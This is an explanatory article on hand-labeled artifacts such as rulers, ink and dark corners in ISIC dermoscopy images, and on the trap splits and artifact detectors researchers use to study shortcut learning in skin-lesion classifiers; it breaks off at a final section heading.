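# Hand-labeled artifacts in ISIC dermoscopy images and the trap splits built from them

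## Dermoscopy images, artifacts and shortcuts

Dermoscopy is close-up photography of the skin through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light. Dermatologists use it to look for skin cancer, and researchers now use large public collections of these images to train and compare computer programs for the same task. Many of the images show more than skin, such as a ruler at the edge, a stroke of surgical ink, or the black rim of a round lens. Researchers call these things artifacts because they appear in the image but are not part of the lesion, the spot being examined.

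Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labeled 3,466 public dermoscopy images by hand for the presence of seven artifacts. They also built training and test sets in which the strong link between artifacts and cancer in training is reversed in the test, so a program that has learned to rely on artifacts does badly. They call these "trap sets", referred to below as trap splits because the trap lies in how the images are divided between training and test.

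### Telling melanoma from benign lesions

The main target is melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Other skin cancers are more common, but *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) attributes 75% of deaths from skin tumors to melanoma. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a five-year survival rate of up to 99% when doctors catch melanoma early and 23% when they catch it late.

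Harmless growths can look much like melanoma. The most important of these is the nevus, or ordinary mole, which grows from the same cells as melanoma. A typical nevus has a symmetric arrangement of color and structure, but atypical nevi are irregular, as melanomas are. Seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth common in older people, can also be mistaken for melanoma. A dermatoscope helps because its polarized light reaches deeper into the skin and reflects less from the surface, revealing structures the naked eye misses.

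Researchers usually reduce all this to one question for a computer, whether the lesion is malignant or benign. The program (a classifier, in practice a neural network) takes an image and returns a score. A higher score means malignancy is more likely.

### The seven artifacts

Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, and they remain unless someone zooms in or crops. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, point out that the price of the device does not predict whether they appear, and that a large lesion may leave the dermatologist no room to zoom. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, so some of the association between dark corners and melanoma could come from lesion size rather than careless photography.

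Hair on the skin crosses the lesion and hides parts of its border and texture. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) deliberately kept images with hair because doctors see hairy skin in practice.

Gel bubbles and gel borders come from the fluid that many dermatoscopes need between glass and skin to make the upper layers of skin more translucent. The Australian practice that supplied part of HAM10000 used ultrasound gel or an alcohol hand gel. Gel bubbles are air trapped in the fluid, and a gel border is the visible edge of the gel where it stops inside the frame. Tschandl and colleagues excluded images in which bubbles obstructed the view, so the bubbles that remain in HAM10000 are milder.

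Clinicians add the rulers and ink that appear in dermoscopy images. The ruler shows the size of the lesion, and the ink, in red, blue, purple, green or black, outlines an area of interest. Doctors may be more likely to measure and mark lesions that worry them, in which case both artifacts would partly reflect the doctor's suspicion.

Patches are colored, often elliptical pieces of material that lie on the skin next to the lesion and can be as noticeable as the lesion.

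Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, searched the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC challenge and found dark corners or borders in 9,187 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). The figure for dark corners and borders depends on the definition used. Wegley and colleagues count shadows as well as solid black frames, whereas Hernández-Pérez and colleagues report a dark frame in about 20% of their Barcelona images, which make up roughly half of the same collection.

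### The image collections

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains the largest public archive of dermoscopic images and has run competitions on them since 2016. The images come from many clinics and kinds of equipment. Pewton and colleagues mention scans of old slides, stills from video, and plastic or glass lenses 10 to 30 mm across, some scratched or dirty.

Two training sets from these competitions matter here, along with one older teaching collection.

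| Collection | Images | Diagnoses | Source of artifact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 subset | 2,594 | melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis | people |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | eight, including two carcinomas | artifact detectors |
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 872 | melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis | people |
| Atlas, clinical | 839 | melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis | none |

The ISIC 2018 subset consists of the training images for Tasks 1 and 2 of that year's challenge, in which competitors outlined lesions and located certain structures inside them. Every image therefore comes with a mask marking the lesion. Task 3, the diagnosis task, had a different training set of 10,015 images, so "ISIC 2018" alone is ambiguous.

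Those 10,015 images are HAM10000, which Tschandl and colleagues assembled from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. They reappear in ISIC 2019. ISIC names two other sources for that set, BCN20000 from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona and a collection called MSK. Barcelona supplied 12,413 training images, so by subtraction 2,903 came from neither HAM10000 nor BCN20000.

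The two large contributors differ in their share of melanomas, which make up 2,857 of the Barcelona images (23%) but only 1,113 of the HAM10000 images (11%). Any feature that helps a classifier tell a Barcelona image from a HAM10000 one is therefore a weak clue to the diagnosis, even if it has no medical meaning.

Some classes in ISIC 2019 also have to be removed before the dataset fits a yes/no question. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) removed basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are malignant but not melanoma, and worked with 20,602 images. They kept actinic keratosis as benign, although Tschandl and colleagues classify it as a non-invasive variant of squamous cell carcinoma. "Benign" in these experiments therefore means roughly "neither melanoma nor an outright carcinoma".

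The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy came on a CD-ROM with a textbook, and also circulates as Derm7pt. It has over 1,000 cases, each with a dermoscopic image and a clinical photograph (a close-up taken without a dermatoscope). *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to 872 dermoscopic images by dropping duplicates and keeping only the three diagnoses of the ISIC 2018 subset. Because the Atlas is for teaching, it has an unusual number of difficult cases. Researchers mostly use it as an external test set, meaning one from a different collection than the training images.

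None of these collections resembles a clinic in its proportion of melanomas to moles. Among real patients, melanomas are extremely rare compared with moles, so a classifier trained on clinical proportions would see too few melanomas to learn from.

### How a classifier comes to depend on rulers

Neural networks normally learn by what is called empirical risk minimization, or ordinary training. For each training image $x_i$ with correct diagnosis $y_i$, a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible:

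$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Training favors any image feature that lowers the average in this formula, whether the feature is medically relevant or an accident of how people took the pictures. When a network relies on an accidental feature instead of signs of the disease, researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 200 melanomas and 800 benign lesions, with a ruler beside 120 of the melanomas and 80 of the benign lesions. Then 60% of the images with a ruler show melanoma, compared with 10% of those without one. Detecting rulers would therefore help a network classify these images, and it is probably much easier than reading a lesion.

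The usual safeguard is to set some images aside at random before training and test on those. It fails here because a random split gives both parts about the same proportion of rulers among melanomas and among benign lesions. The ruler is therefore as useful in the test as it was in training. The network's score goes up, and the score alone isn't enough to tell that rulers are the reason. This shortcut stops working in a clinic where nobody uses a ruler, or where everybody does. A network that ignored rulers could easily get a lower test score than one that exploits them, as Bissoto and colleagues noted in 2020, and anyone who chose between the two by test score would then pick the wrong one.

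### Measuring the score: AUC

Most of the studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two melanomas get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign lesions get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first melanoma scores higher than all three benign lesions and the second scores higher than two, so the melanoma ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, benign lesions score higher than melanomas more often than not, so reversing the scores would improve the ranking.

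AUC does not depend on how many images of each kind there are, which matters in collections with such artificial proportions. In the invented collection above, a program that always answers "benign" is right 80% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. In a similar check in their 2019 paper, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on entirely blank images and got an AUC of 50%.

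A program could score the images in that collection by rulers alone, giving 1 to images with a ruler and 0 to all others. Rulers appear with 60% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions, so a random melanoma outscores a random benign lesion with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the two tie with probability 0.42. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. If the two ruler rates are swapped in the test set, the same program's AUC falls to 0.25, which is the kind of drop a trap split is designed to cause.

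### Measuring the clue: correlation

To say how strongly an artifact goes with malignancy, the studies use a correlation between two yes/no variables: is the artifact present, and is the lesion malignant? Let $a$ be the number of images with both, $b$ the number with the artifact only, $c$ the number with malignancy only, and $d$ the number with neither. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

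The value runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association and a negative sign when the artifact goes with benign lesions. For the invented rulers, $a$ = 120, $b$ = 80, $c$ = 80 and $d$ = 720, which gives 80,000/160,000 = 0.5. (The papers report Spearman's rank correlation. For two yes/no variables it comes to the same number.)

The real correlations are much weaker. When Bissoto and colleagues divided their ISIC 2019 images at random in 2022, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.142 in the training part and 0.162 in the test part. For dark corners it was 0.119 and 0.135. Patches and hair were more common in benign lesions, with melanoma correlations of −0.138 and −0.104 in the training part and similar values in the test part. The correlation for ink stayed at or below 0.03, although ink looks like the most obvious giveaway. Software inferred these artifact labels, so the exact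 values should be treated with some caution, but the two parts agree, as expected from a random split.

A correlation of about 0.15 helps a classifier only a little. In the invented collection, rulers would have this correlation with melanoma if they lay beside 25% of the melanomas and 12% of the benign lesions, and a program that looked only for rulers would then have an AUC of 0.565. Bissoto, Valle and Avila also found only modest correlations in their hand-labeled images. To explain the bias they suspected in classifiers, they suggested that networks may combine several weak clues into a strong one, but they thought it more probable that the bias comes from subtle differences in equipment or procedure that no human annotator would notice.

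Networks can learn such a clue when it is strong enough. In a 2022 experiment that Pewton and colleagues summarize, Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier on ISIC images in which colored patches occurred only with benign lesions. The classifier relied partly on the patches to classify lesions as benign, and misdiagnoses rose significantly when the researchers pasted patches into images of malignant lesions. But a patch perfectly predicted a benign lesion in that training set, and a correlation of −0.14 is much weaker. The labels and the reversed splits were an attempt to find out whether, in this less extreme case, classifiers that score well on these collections owe their scores to the seven artifacts, and if so, whether any correction can make them rely on the lesion instead.

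## How the artifacts were labeled by hand

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues labeled 3,466 images for seven artifacts, marking each artifact as present or absent in each image. This produced 24,262 labels, about three quarters of them on the ISIC 2018 subset and the rest on the Atlas. The Atlas had no gel borders or patches, so the two collections can be compared only on the other five artifacts.

They labeled the artifacts instead of erasing everything outside the lesion, because the surrounding skin may hold legitimate clues to the diagnosis. Labeling leaves the images intact and lets researchers study one artifact at a time.

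The three authors published very little about the labeling itself. They write that they annotated the images manually, illustrate the seven artifacts, and thank a colleague for the annotation tool. They do not say who looked at the images, how many people took part, or whether anyone looked at an image twice, and they give no written rules for doubtful cases and no measure of agreement. The authors, who worked in computing and engineering departments, probably did some or all of the labeling themselves.

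The apparent lack of a dermatologist is probably a minor problem, since recognizing a ruler takes no medical training. The lack of labeling rules is a bigger problem. Hair ranges from a single pale strand to a dense mat, and a corner can be black or only slightly darker than the middle of the picture. Whoever labeled the images had to decide how much hair or darkening counted as "present", and someone else might have labeled the same images differently.

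### How strongly the artifacts go with malignancy

Bissoto and colleagues list each artifact's correlation with a malignant diagnosis in their slides for the 2020 workshop. The figures are probably for the ISIC 2018 subset, since only that collection has patches and gel borders. The table compares them with the correlations Bissoto and colleagues found in 2022 in the training part of a random split of ISIC 2019, where software had inferred the labels.

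| Artifact | Hand labels (2020) | Inferred labels, ISIC 2019 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.10 | 0.142 |
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.119 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.023 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.104 |
| Gel borders | −0.10 | 0.000 |
| Patches | −0.13 | −0.138 |

In a sample of 2,594 images, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.04 in either direction. Gel bubbles therefore have no detectable link with the diagnosis in the hand-labeled images, and the other six artifacts have a weak one.

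Rulers, dark corners, hair and patches have similar correlations with diagnosis in both columns. Gel borders are linked with benign lesions in only one column, and the correlation for ink changes sign. The labels do not necessarily explain these differences, because the two sets contain different images and the benign class is broader in ISIC 2019. In the hand-labeled images, ink appeared slightly more often beside benign lesions, although doctors may well ink the lesions that worry them.

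A rough calculation gives an idea of how far a network could get by adding up several weak clues, the first of the two explanations that Bissoto and colleagues offered. If the seven artifacts occurred independently of one another, the best weighted sum of them would have a correlation with malignancy of

$$R = \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.23$$

This is nearly twice the strongest single correlation. With melanoma in one image out of five and scores that roughly follow a bell curve, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. Real artifacts do not occur independently, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A network would also have to detect all seven artifacts reliably to reach it.

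In *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) write that the artifacts together are enough to distract a network, even if each correlation is small. In the slides for the paper, however, they call the correlations mild and expect that making a network robust to artifacts would hardly change any score. They give this as the reason for amplifying the correlations artificially.

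In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues preferred hidden differences in equipment and procedure as the explanation, which has some outside support. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which networks easily told camera models apart. In their 2023 slides, Bissoto and colleagues list imaging devices and protocols among the sources of bias that lack annotation, and leave open how to handle a bias that spreads evenly over the whole image.

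The two explanations can both be true, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, and they may be hard to tell apart. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) traces artifacts to each hospital's way of taking pictures and treats the hospitals' participation in the dataset as a source of selection bias. If one hospital put a ruler in every picture and also contributed an unusual number of melanomas, rulers would correlate with melanoma across the whole collection, but they would not help predict the diagnosis within that hospital. Computing the correlations separately for each hospital would help distinguish the two explanations, but the 2020 analysis pools the images.

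Labeling errors are another possibility, given the missing quality check. In the invented collection, rulers lie beside 25% of the melanomas and 12% of the benign lesions, a correlation of 0.15. A labeler who missed one ruler in ten and saw a ruler in 5% of the images that have none would record rates of about 26% and 15%, and the correlation would fall to 0.12. Errors on this scale would make weak correlations look weaker but could not hide a strong one. This holds only if the errors are equally common in malignant and benign images. Bissoto and colleagues do not say whether the labelers knew the diagnoses. If the labelers did, the correlations could have shifted in either direction.

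### Later annotation sets

Other groups have since labeled artifacts in ISIC images, but their labels record different things. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei kept the yes/no label for whole images but labeled only ink and rulers, because earlier research had documented that both harm classifiers. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, also labeled whole images. Of their 6,000 images, 2,000 were real and the rest came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images similar to their training images.

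Bissoto and colleagues moved to marking points on the artifacts in 2023. Wegley and colleagues moved to masks in 2026, marking every pixel of each artifact.

| Annotation set | Images | What a label covers | Artifacts | Labelers | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues (2020) | 3,466 | whole image | all seven | not named | none reported |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | 35,574 | whole image | ink, rulers | not named | second look at ink labels |
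| Mikołajczyk and colleagues | 6,000 | whole image | hair, frames, rulers, "other" | one trained professional | kappa on a small subsample |
| Bissoto and colleagues (2023) | over 10,000 | points | dark corners, rulers, ink, patches | not named | none reported |
| Wegley and colleagues | 25,331 | pixels | dark corners, ink, hair, rulers | four teams | reviewers for dark corners and ink |

The largest sets needed help from software. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used color thresholding to flag images with pixels in certain color ranges as containing ink, then checked the labels by hand. Checking the flagged images removes false alarms, such as a bluish lesion, but finding missed ink requires checking the unflagged images too. They do not say how extensive their check was. They labeled the rulers entirely by hand.

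Wegley and colleagues used a network called ChimeraNet to draw the first version of the hair and ruler masks. On images from HAM10000, it classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but most pixels show plain skin, so an empty mask would also get most of them right. A better measure is the Jaccard index, the number of pixels marked in both the network's mask and the reference mask, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. ChimeraNet scored 0.65, so the two masks disagreed on about a third of the area marked in either.

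Annotators then corrected the masks where they thought it necessary. Wegley and colleagues do not report how many masks the annotators changed, and elsewhere they describe the hair and ruler masks as automatically generated. Their final audit covered only ink and dark corners, so the ruler masks were checked less thoroughly.

People drew the ink and dark-corner masks by hand in ordinary image editors. To mark ink, an annotator laid a half-transparent black layer over the photograph and traced each mark in bright green. To mark dark corners, the annotator resized a black circle until it covered everything free of shadow, and the area outside the circle counted as dark. Each team specialized in one kind of annotation and met regularly to agree on questions such as how to tell ink from debris. Three people then reviewed the ink masks and two reviewed the dark-corner masks, and senior investigators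 helped resolve disagreements.

The 2023 points are much quicker to make than masks. Bissoto and colleagues placed them on artifacts in the test images of their trap splits, for a correction method that suppresses the parts of a network that respond most strongly at those points. They left out hair, gel bubbles and gel borders because a few points cannot describe them well. The figure of over 10,000 images comes from Bissoto's doctoral thesis, *Avaliação e mitigação de vieses em análise de lesões de pele*. A single test set in these experiments has about 6,200 images, so the total presumably covers several overlapping test sets.

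None of the later sets covers all seven artifacts. Patches, which had the strongest correlation in the 2020 labels, have no pixel masks, and gel borders have no separate label in any of the later sets.

### How far labelers agree

Counting how often two people give the same answer is misleading for a rare artifact. Wegley and colleagues found ink in about 2.5% of images. Two people who each marked 2.5% of the images at random would agree on 95% of them, nearly always because both had answered no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

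$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of images on which the two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 1,000 images for ink, and each marks 25, with 15 images marked by both. They disagree on 20 images, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.98. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.951, so kappa is only 0.59. If each had marked half of the images instead, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

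Mikołajczyk and colleagues are the only ones in the table who report kappa. Their main labeler had worked with the ISIC collection and its biases for over four years, and they measured agreement on what they call a small subsample. Mean kappa was above 70%, or 0.70 on the scale used here. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for "other", but the paper does not list values by category, so agreement in one category could be well below the mean.

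The low agreement on "other" matters for the 2020 labels because that category includes gel, air bubbles, ink and patches, which are four of the seven artifacts. But it also includes dates, numbers, paper, light reflections and dust, and people may disagree about such a mixed category without disagreeing about ink. The low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt the labels for those four artifacts, but it doesn't show that the labels are unreliable. Labeling a few hundred images from the ISIC 2018 subset a second time would be a more direct test.

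Counts from Mikołajczyk and colleagues provide a different kind of check on the 2020 labels. In their real images, 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant, rulers appear in 211 of the benign and 287 of the malignant, a correlation of 0.09 with malignancy. The counts for their three types of hair (normal, dense and short) add up to 622 for benign and 545 for malignant images, a correlation of −0.08. The 2020 labels, made by different labelers on a different selection of ISIC images, give almost the same correlations, 0.10 for rulers and −0.08 for hair. This match makes large systematic errors in the 2020 labels for hair and rulers less likely, though it does not show that any individual label is right.

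The correlation between dark corners and malignancy is 0.08 in the 2020 labels but 0.27 in those of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who found what they call frames in 57 benign and 251 malignant images. The difference may come partly from their definition, which includes white rings and black rectangular edges as well as dark corners, and partly from their choice of images. They combined the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections, and if most of the malignant images came from one and most of the benign images from the other, a frame would partly indicate which collection an image belongs to.

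The pixel masks also lack agreement figures, although Wegley and colleagues describe the most thorough review of any of these sets. Their reviewers settled disagreements and kept only the final mask, so users cannot tell which images the reviewers disputed.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes/no label gives a faint shadow the same weight as a thick black ring, and the generated images show how much information this can lose. One of the GANs produced frames in 84 of 1,000 benign images and 365 of 1,000 malignant ones, a correlation of 0.34 between frames and malignancy. But the frames in the benign images were almost invisible, only faint shading or rectangles a few pixels wide, while those in the malignant images were large black rings or strong shading. If Mikołajczyk and colleagues had labeled only heavy frames, the counts would have been 0 and 365, and the correlation 0.47. The difference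 is probably less extreme in real photographs, but the weak correlation for dark corners in the 2020 labels could hide a stronger one for heavy dark corners.

Merging artifacts into one category also loses information. Mikołajczyk and colleagues looked through the images and noticed that their GANs produced pen marks only beside benign lesions. The counts do not show this because pen marks are part of "other", which also includes many malignant images. A GAN also tended to put two rulers in a single benign image, which a yes/no label cannot record.

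The labels also omit color and position, and a network may use both. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues took an image with a patch and looked for the images that a network treated as most similar to it. For a network trained with the lesions covered, these images had patches of similar colors. In some cases, a network trained on unaltered images grouped them by oval outline rather than by artifact, and the outline could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. This feature spans several of the human categories, so none of the seven labels would fully capture it.

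The labels also do not distinguish a ruler at the edge of the image from one that touches the lesion, or a stray hair on healthy skin from hair that hides half of a mole. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that cutting out a region of the image cannot separate an artifact from the lesion beneath it. Measuring how often artifacts overlap lesions requires outlines of both. ISIC supplied lesion masks for the 2018 subset, but the 2020 labels contain no artifact outlines to compare with them.

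Even with pixel masks, annotators have to judge where a faint dark corner ends, because the shadow fades gradually toward the center. Wegley and colleagues sent masks back for correction when the marked area reached into normal skin or missed some of the darkening, but they give no brightness value at which a shadow begins. Points avoid part of this problem because an annotator can put them where the corner is clearly black. Bissoto and colleagues similarly argue for points over lesion masks, on which annotators often disagree.

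### Which files are public

Bissoto and colleagues released the 2020 labels on GitHub, along with their data splits and code. They also announced the release of a subset of the 2023 annotations. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei published their implementation on GitHub as well.

Mikołajczyk keeps her group's annotations there under the account AgaMiko, in a repository with the same title as the paper. In June 2026 an index of scientific software still listed the repository as public, with a download link for the annotations and generated images and a license that permits free reuse of its contents.

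Wegley and colleagues deposited their masks with Missouri University of Science and Technology in 2026, as separate downloads for ink, for dark corners, and for hair and rulers together. Because hair and rulers share one mask, a researcher who wants only the rulers has to separate them first. The images come from ISIC, and the mask file names match theirs.

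## Extending the labels with artifact detectors

ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images, almost ten times as many as the ISIC 2018 subset, but it came without artifact labels. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained seven artifact detectors on their human labels and used them to label ISIC 2019 instead of labeling it by hand. They list this among their failed attempts because the extra data did not improve the correction method they were testing. Two years later they returned to the idea and built new trap splits on ISIC 2019, so these larger splits depend on labels inferred by software.

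### One detector per artifact

An artifact detector works like a skin lesion classifier, but it predicts whether an artifact, such as a ruler, is present in the image. For the 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate Inception-v4, a deep network for images, for each artifact. They started from a version already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, and continued training on the ISIC 2018 subset, 32 images at a time. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network's parameters, started at 0.001 and dropped to 0.0001 after 25 passes through the images.

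They also cropped, rotated, flipped and recolored the training images at random. This makes a small collection more varied, but a crop can cut off a dark corner or a ruler at the edge. The image is still labeled "present", so the detector learns from a mislabeled example. The effect is probably small if the crops keep most of the picture.

A detector also learns the habits of whoever labeled its training images. If the labelers ignored single pale hairs, the hair detector will tend to miss them in ISIC 2019.

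The detector outputs a score, and turning scores into yes/no labels requires a cutoff. Bissoto and colleagues do not give the cutoffs they used. They report only AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff.

### Scores on ISIC and on the Atlas

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested the detectors on ISIC 2018 images, presumably held out from training, and on the Atlas. They repeated both tests with a black box hiding 90% of each image. The table gives the AUCs in percent.

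| Artifact | ISIC | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 95.6 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| Hair | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 71.4 |
| Gel borders | 93.4 | 79.6 | – | – |
| Gel bubbles | 85.3 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| Rulers | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Ink | 97.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 50.1 |
| Patches | 98.2 | 97.9 | – | – |

On uncovered ISIC images, the detectors' AUCs range from 85.3% for gel bubbles to 98.2% for rulers and patches. Every detector that could be compared did worse on the Atlas, with the largest drops for rulers (to 70.3%) and ink (to 75.7%). A plausible reason for the ruler drop is that the Atlas has a different style of ruler, as Bissoto and colleagues noticed in 2022.

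A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of images with the artifact that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of images without the artifact that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the scores of images with and without ink follow two bell curves of equal width. At a specificity of 95%, an AUC of 97.8% would then correspond to a sensitivity of about 89%, and an AUC of 75.7% to a sensitivity of only about 25%.

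Performance on ISIC 2019 probably falls between the two tests. The collection comes from the same archive as the training images, but Barcelona supplied about half of it, and Bissoto and colleagues do not say how many Barcelona images the detectors were trained on. If there were few, the detectors would probably perform about as well on Barcelona's rulers as on the Atlas's.

### What leaks through when 90% of the image is covered

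Bissoto and colleagues interpret the scores on covered images as evidence that networks have a worrying ability to identify artifacts in heavily altered pictures. Patches are the extreme case, with an AUC of 97.9% on covered images and 98.2% on whole ones. These scores show that the network could tell which images had a patch, but not whether it did so by seeing the patch.

Part of the artifact may remain visible. A centered box with the same proportions as the image leaves a strip along each side that is about 2.6% of the image's width, or roughly 8 pixels in an image 300 pixels wide. Dark corners and many rulers reach into this strip. A large patch can too, and a few pixels of strong color may be enough to identify it.

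The position of the box is another possible clue, because it shows roughly where the lesion is. Bissoto and colleagues saw this kind of clue affect a network they had trained to diagnose lesions, not to detect artifacts. They covered the lesions with boxes and replaced the background with an average image, which erased the patches. The network still grouped together the images that had contained patches, because the lesions in those images lay in the left part of the frame.

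The strip also shows skin tone, lighting and the camera's colors. If most of the patches came from one clinic, a network could predict "patch" by recognizing the clinic instead of detecting the patch itself.

The ink scores suggest that some clue of this kind was involved. The ink detector scored 81.4% on covered ISIC images but only 50.1%, which is chance, on covered Atlas images. If it had relied on visible ink at the edges, it should have beaten chance on the Atlas too, unless ink there rarely reaches the edge. It seems more likely that the detector had learned something peculiar to the ISIC images.

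The score for dark corners rose instead on the Atlas, from 86.0% on whole images to 92.7% on covered ones. Covering everything but the border may have helped by hiding other dark, rounded outlines, such as that of a large lesion, which a detector can confuse with dark corners. The rise could also be due to chance, because Bissoto and colleagues describe dark corners as rare in the Atlas. With 20 such images, for example, an AUC of 86% would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

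These clues matter for the inferred labels because they are also visible in uncovered images. A detector can score 98% on ISIC images partly by recognizing where a photograph comes from, and its mistakes on ISIC 2019 would then depend on the hospital.

### How wrong labels change a correlation

Let $p$ be the true proportion of images with an artifact, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $t$ its specificity. The detector flags a share $s$ of the images that have the artifact and a share $1-t$ of those that do not, so the proportion it flags is

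$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t) = (1-t) + p\,(s+t-1)$$

If $s$ and $t$ are the same for malignant and benign images, the term $1-t$ cancels when one proportion is subtracted from the other:

$$q_{\text{mal}} - q_{\text{ben}} = (s+t-1)\,(p_{\text{mal}} - p_{\text{ben}})$$

The difference measured with the labels is therefore the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the earlier example, the labeler missed one ruler in ten and saw a ruler in 5% of the images without one, so sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.95, and the factor is 0.85. If both rates were 0.65, roughly what the bell curves give for the Atlas ruler score, the factor would be 0.30, and the correlation of 0.15 in that example would fall to about 0.03.

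A detector's positive labels are least reliable for rare artifacts, because the many images without the artifact produce many false alarms. For ink, which Wegley and colleagues found in 621 of the 25,331 images, I again assume a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. These rates are invented, since nobody has reported the real ones, but they are close to what the bell curves give for ink on ISIC.

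| | Labeled "ink" | Labeled "no ink" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink in the image | 559 | 62 | 621 |
| No ink in the image | 1,236 | 23,474 | 24,710 |
| Total | 1,795 | 23,536 | 25,331 |

The detector would find nearly all the inked images, but only 31% of the images it labels as inked would contain ink. The correlation between the label and real ink would be 0.51. If errors are equally common in both diagnoses, the correlation between the ink label and malignancy would be about half as strong as the correlation between real ink and malignancy.

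When researchers use the same labels to build a trap split, the distortion is reversed. They sort images by the label, so the label has the correlation with malignancy that they want, but real ink has a weaker one because some labels are wrong. In this example, a training set with a correlation of 0.10 between the ink label and malignancy would have a correlation of about 0.05 between real ink and malignancy. A classifier trained on it would gain less from using ink than the published correlation suggests.

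Errors also add up when all seven labels must be right at once. This is the case for environments, which group training images by their combination of artifacts. If each detector were right on 95% of images and the mistakes were independent, all seven labels would be right on only about 70% of images (0.95 to the seventh power). The other 30% would be in the wrong group.

### When the errors depend on the hospital

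Detector errors that vary from hospital to hospital can create a correlation, whereas evenly spread errors can only weaken one. Melanomas make up 23% of the Barcelona images in ISIC 2019 and 11% of HAM10000. If no image in either collection had a certain artifact, but the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the Barcelona images and 2% of the HAM10000 images, it would flag 15% of the melanomas and 11% of the other images. The labels for this nonexistent artifact would have a correlation of 0.04 with melanoma, higher than the 0.023 reported for ink.

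A useless ruler detector that flagged every Barcelona image and no others would do far more damage. Its labels would have a correlation of 0.155 with melanoma across the two collections, slightly higher than the 0.142 that Bissoto and colleagues found for rulers in their random training set. This doesn't discredit the ruler figure, since human labels also link rulers with malignancy, but a correlation of this size is weak evidence that the detector works.

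A detector with a high AUC can still mislabel many images at a fixed cutoff. If one hospital's lighting raised all the scores by the same amount, the detector would rank that hospital's images as well as before, but more of the clean ones would score above the cutoff.

The detectors' errors could also depend on the lesion. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, so if a detector sometimes mistakes the edge of a large lesion for a dark corner, it will do so more often in malignant images. This could help explain why dark corners correlate more strongly with malignancy in the inferred labels than in the human ones, since errors spread evenly across images would weaken the correlation. But the two sets of labels cover different images, so comparing them can't show whether the detectors inflated the correlation.

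### No published check on ISIC 2019

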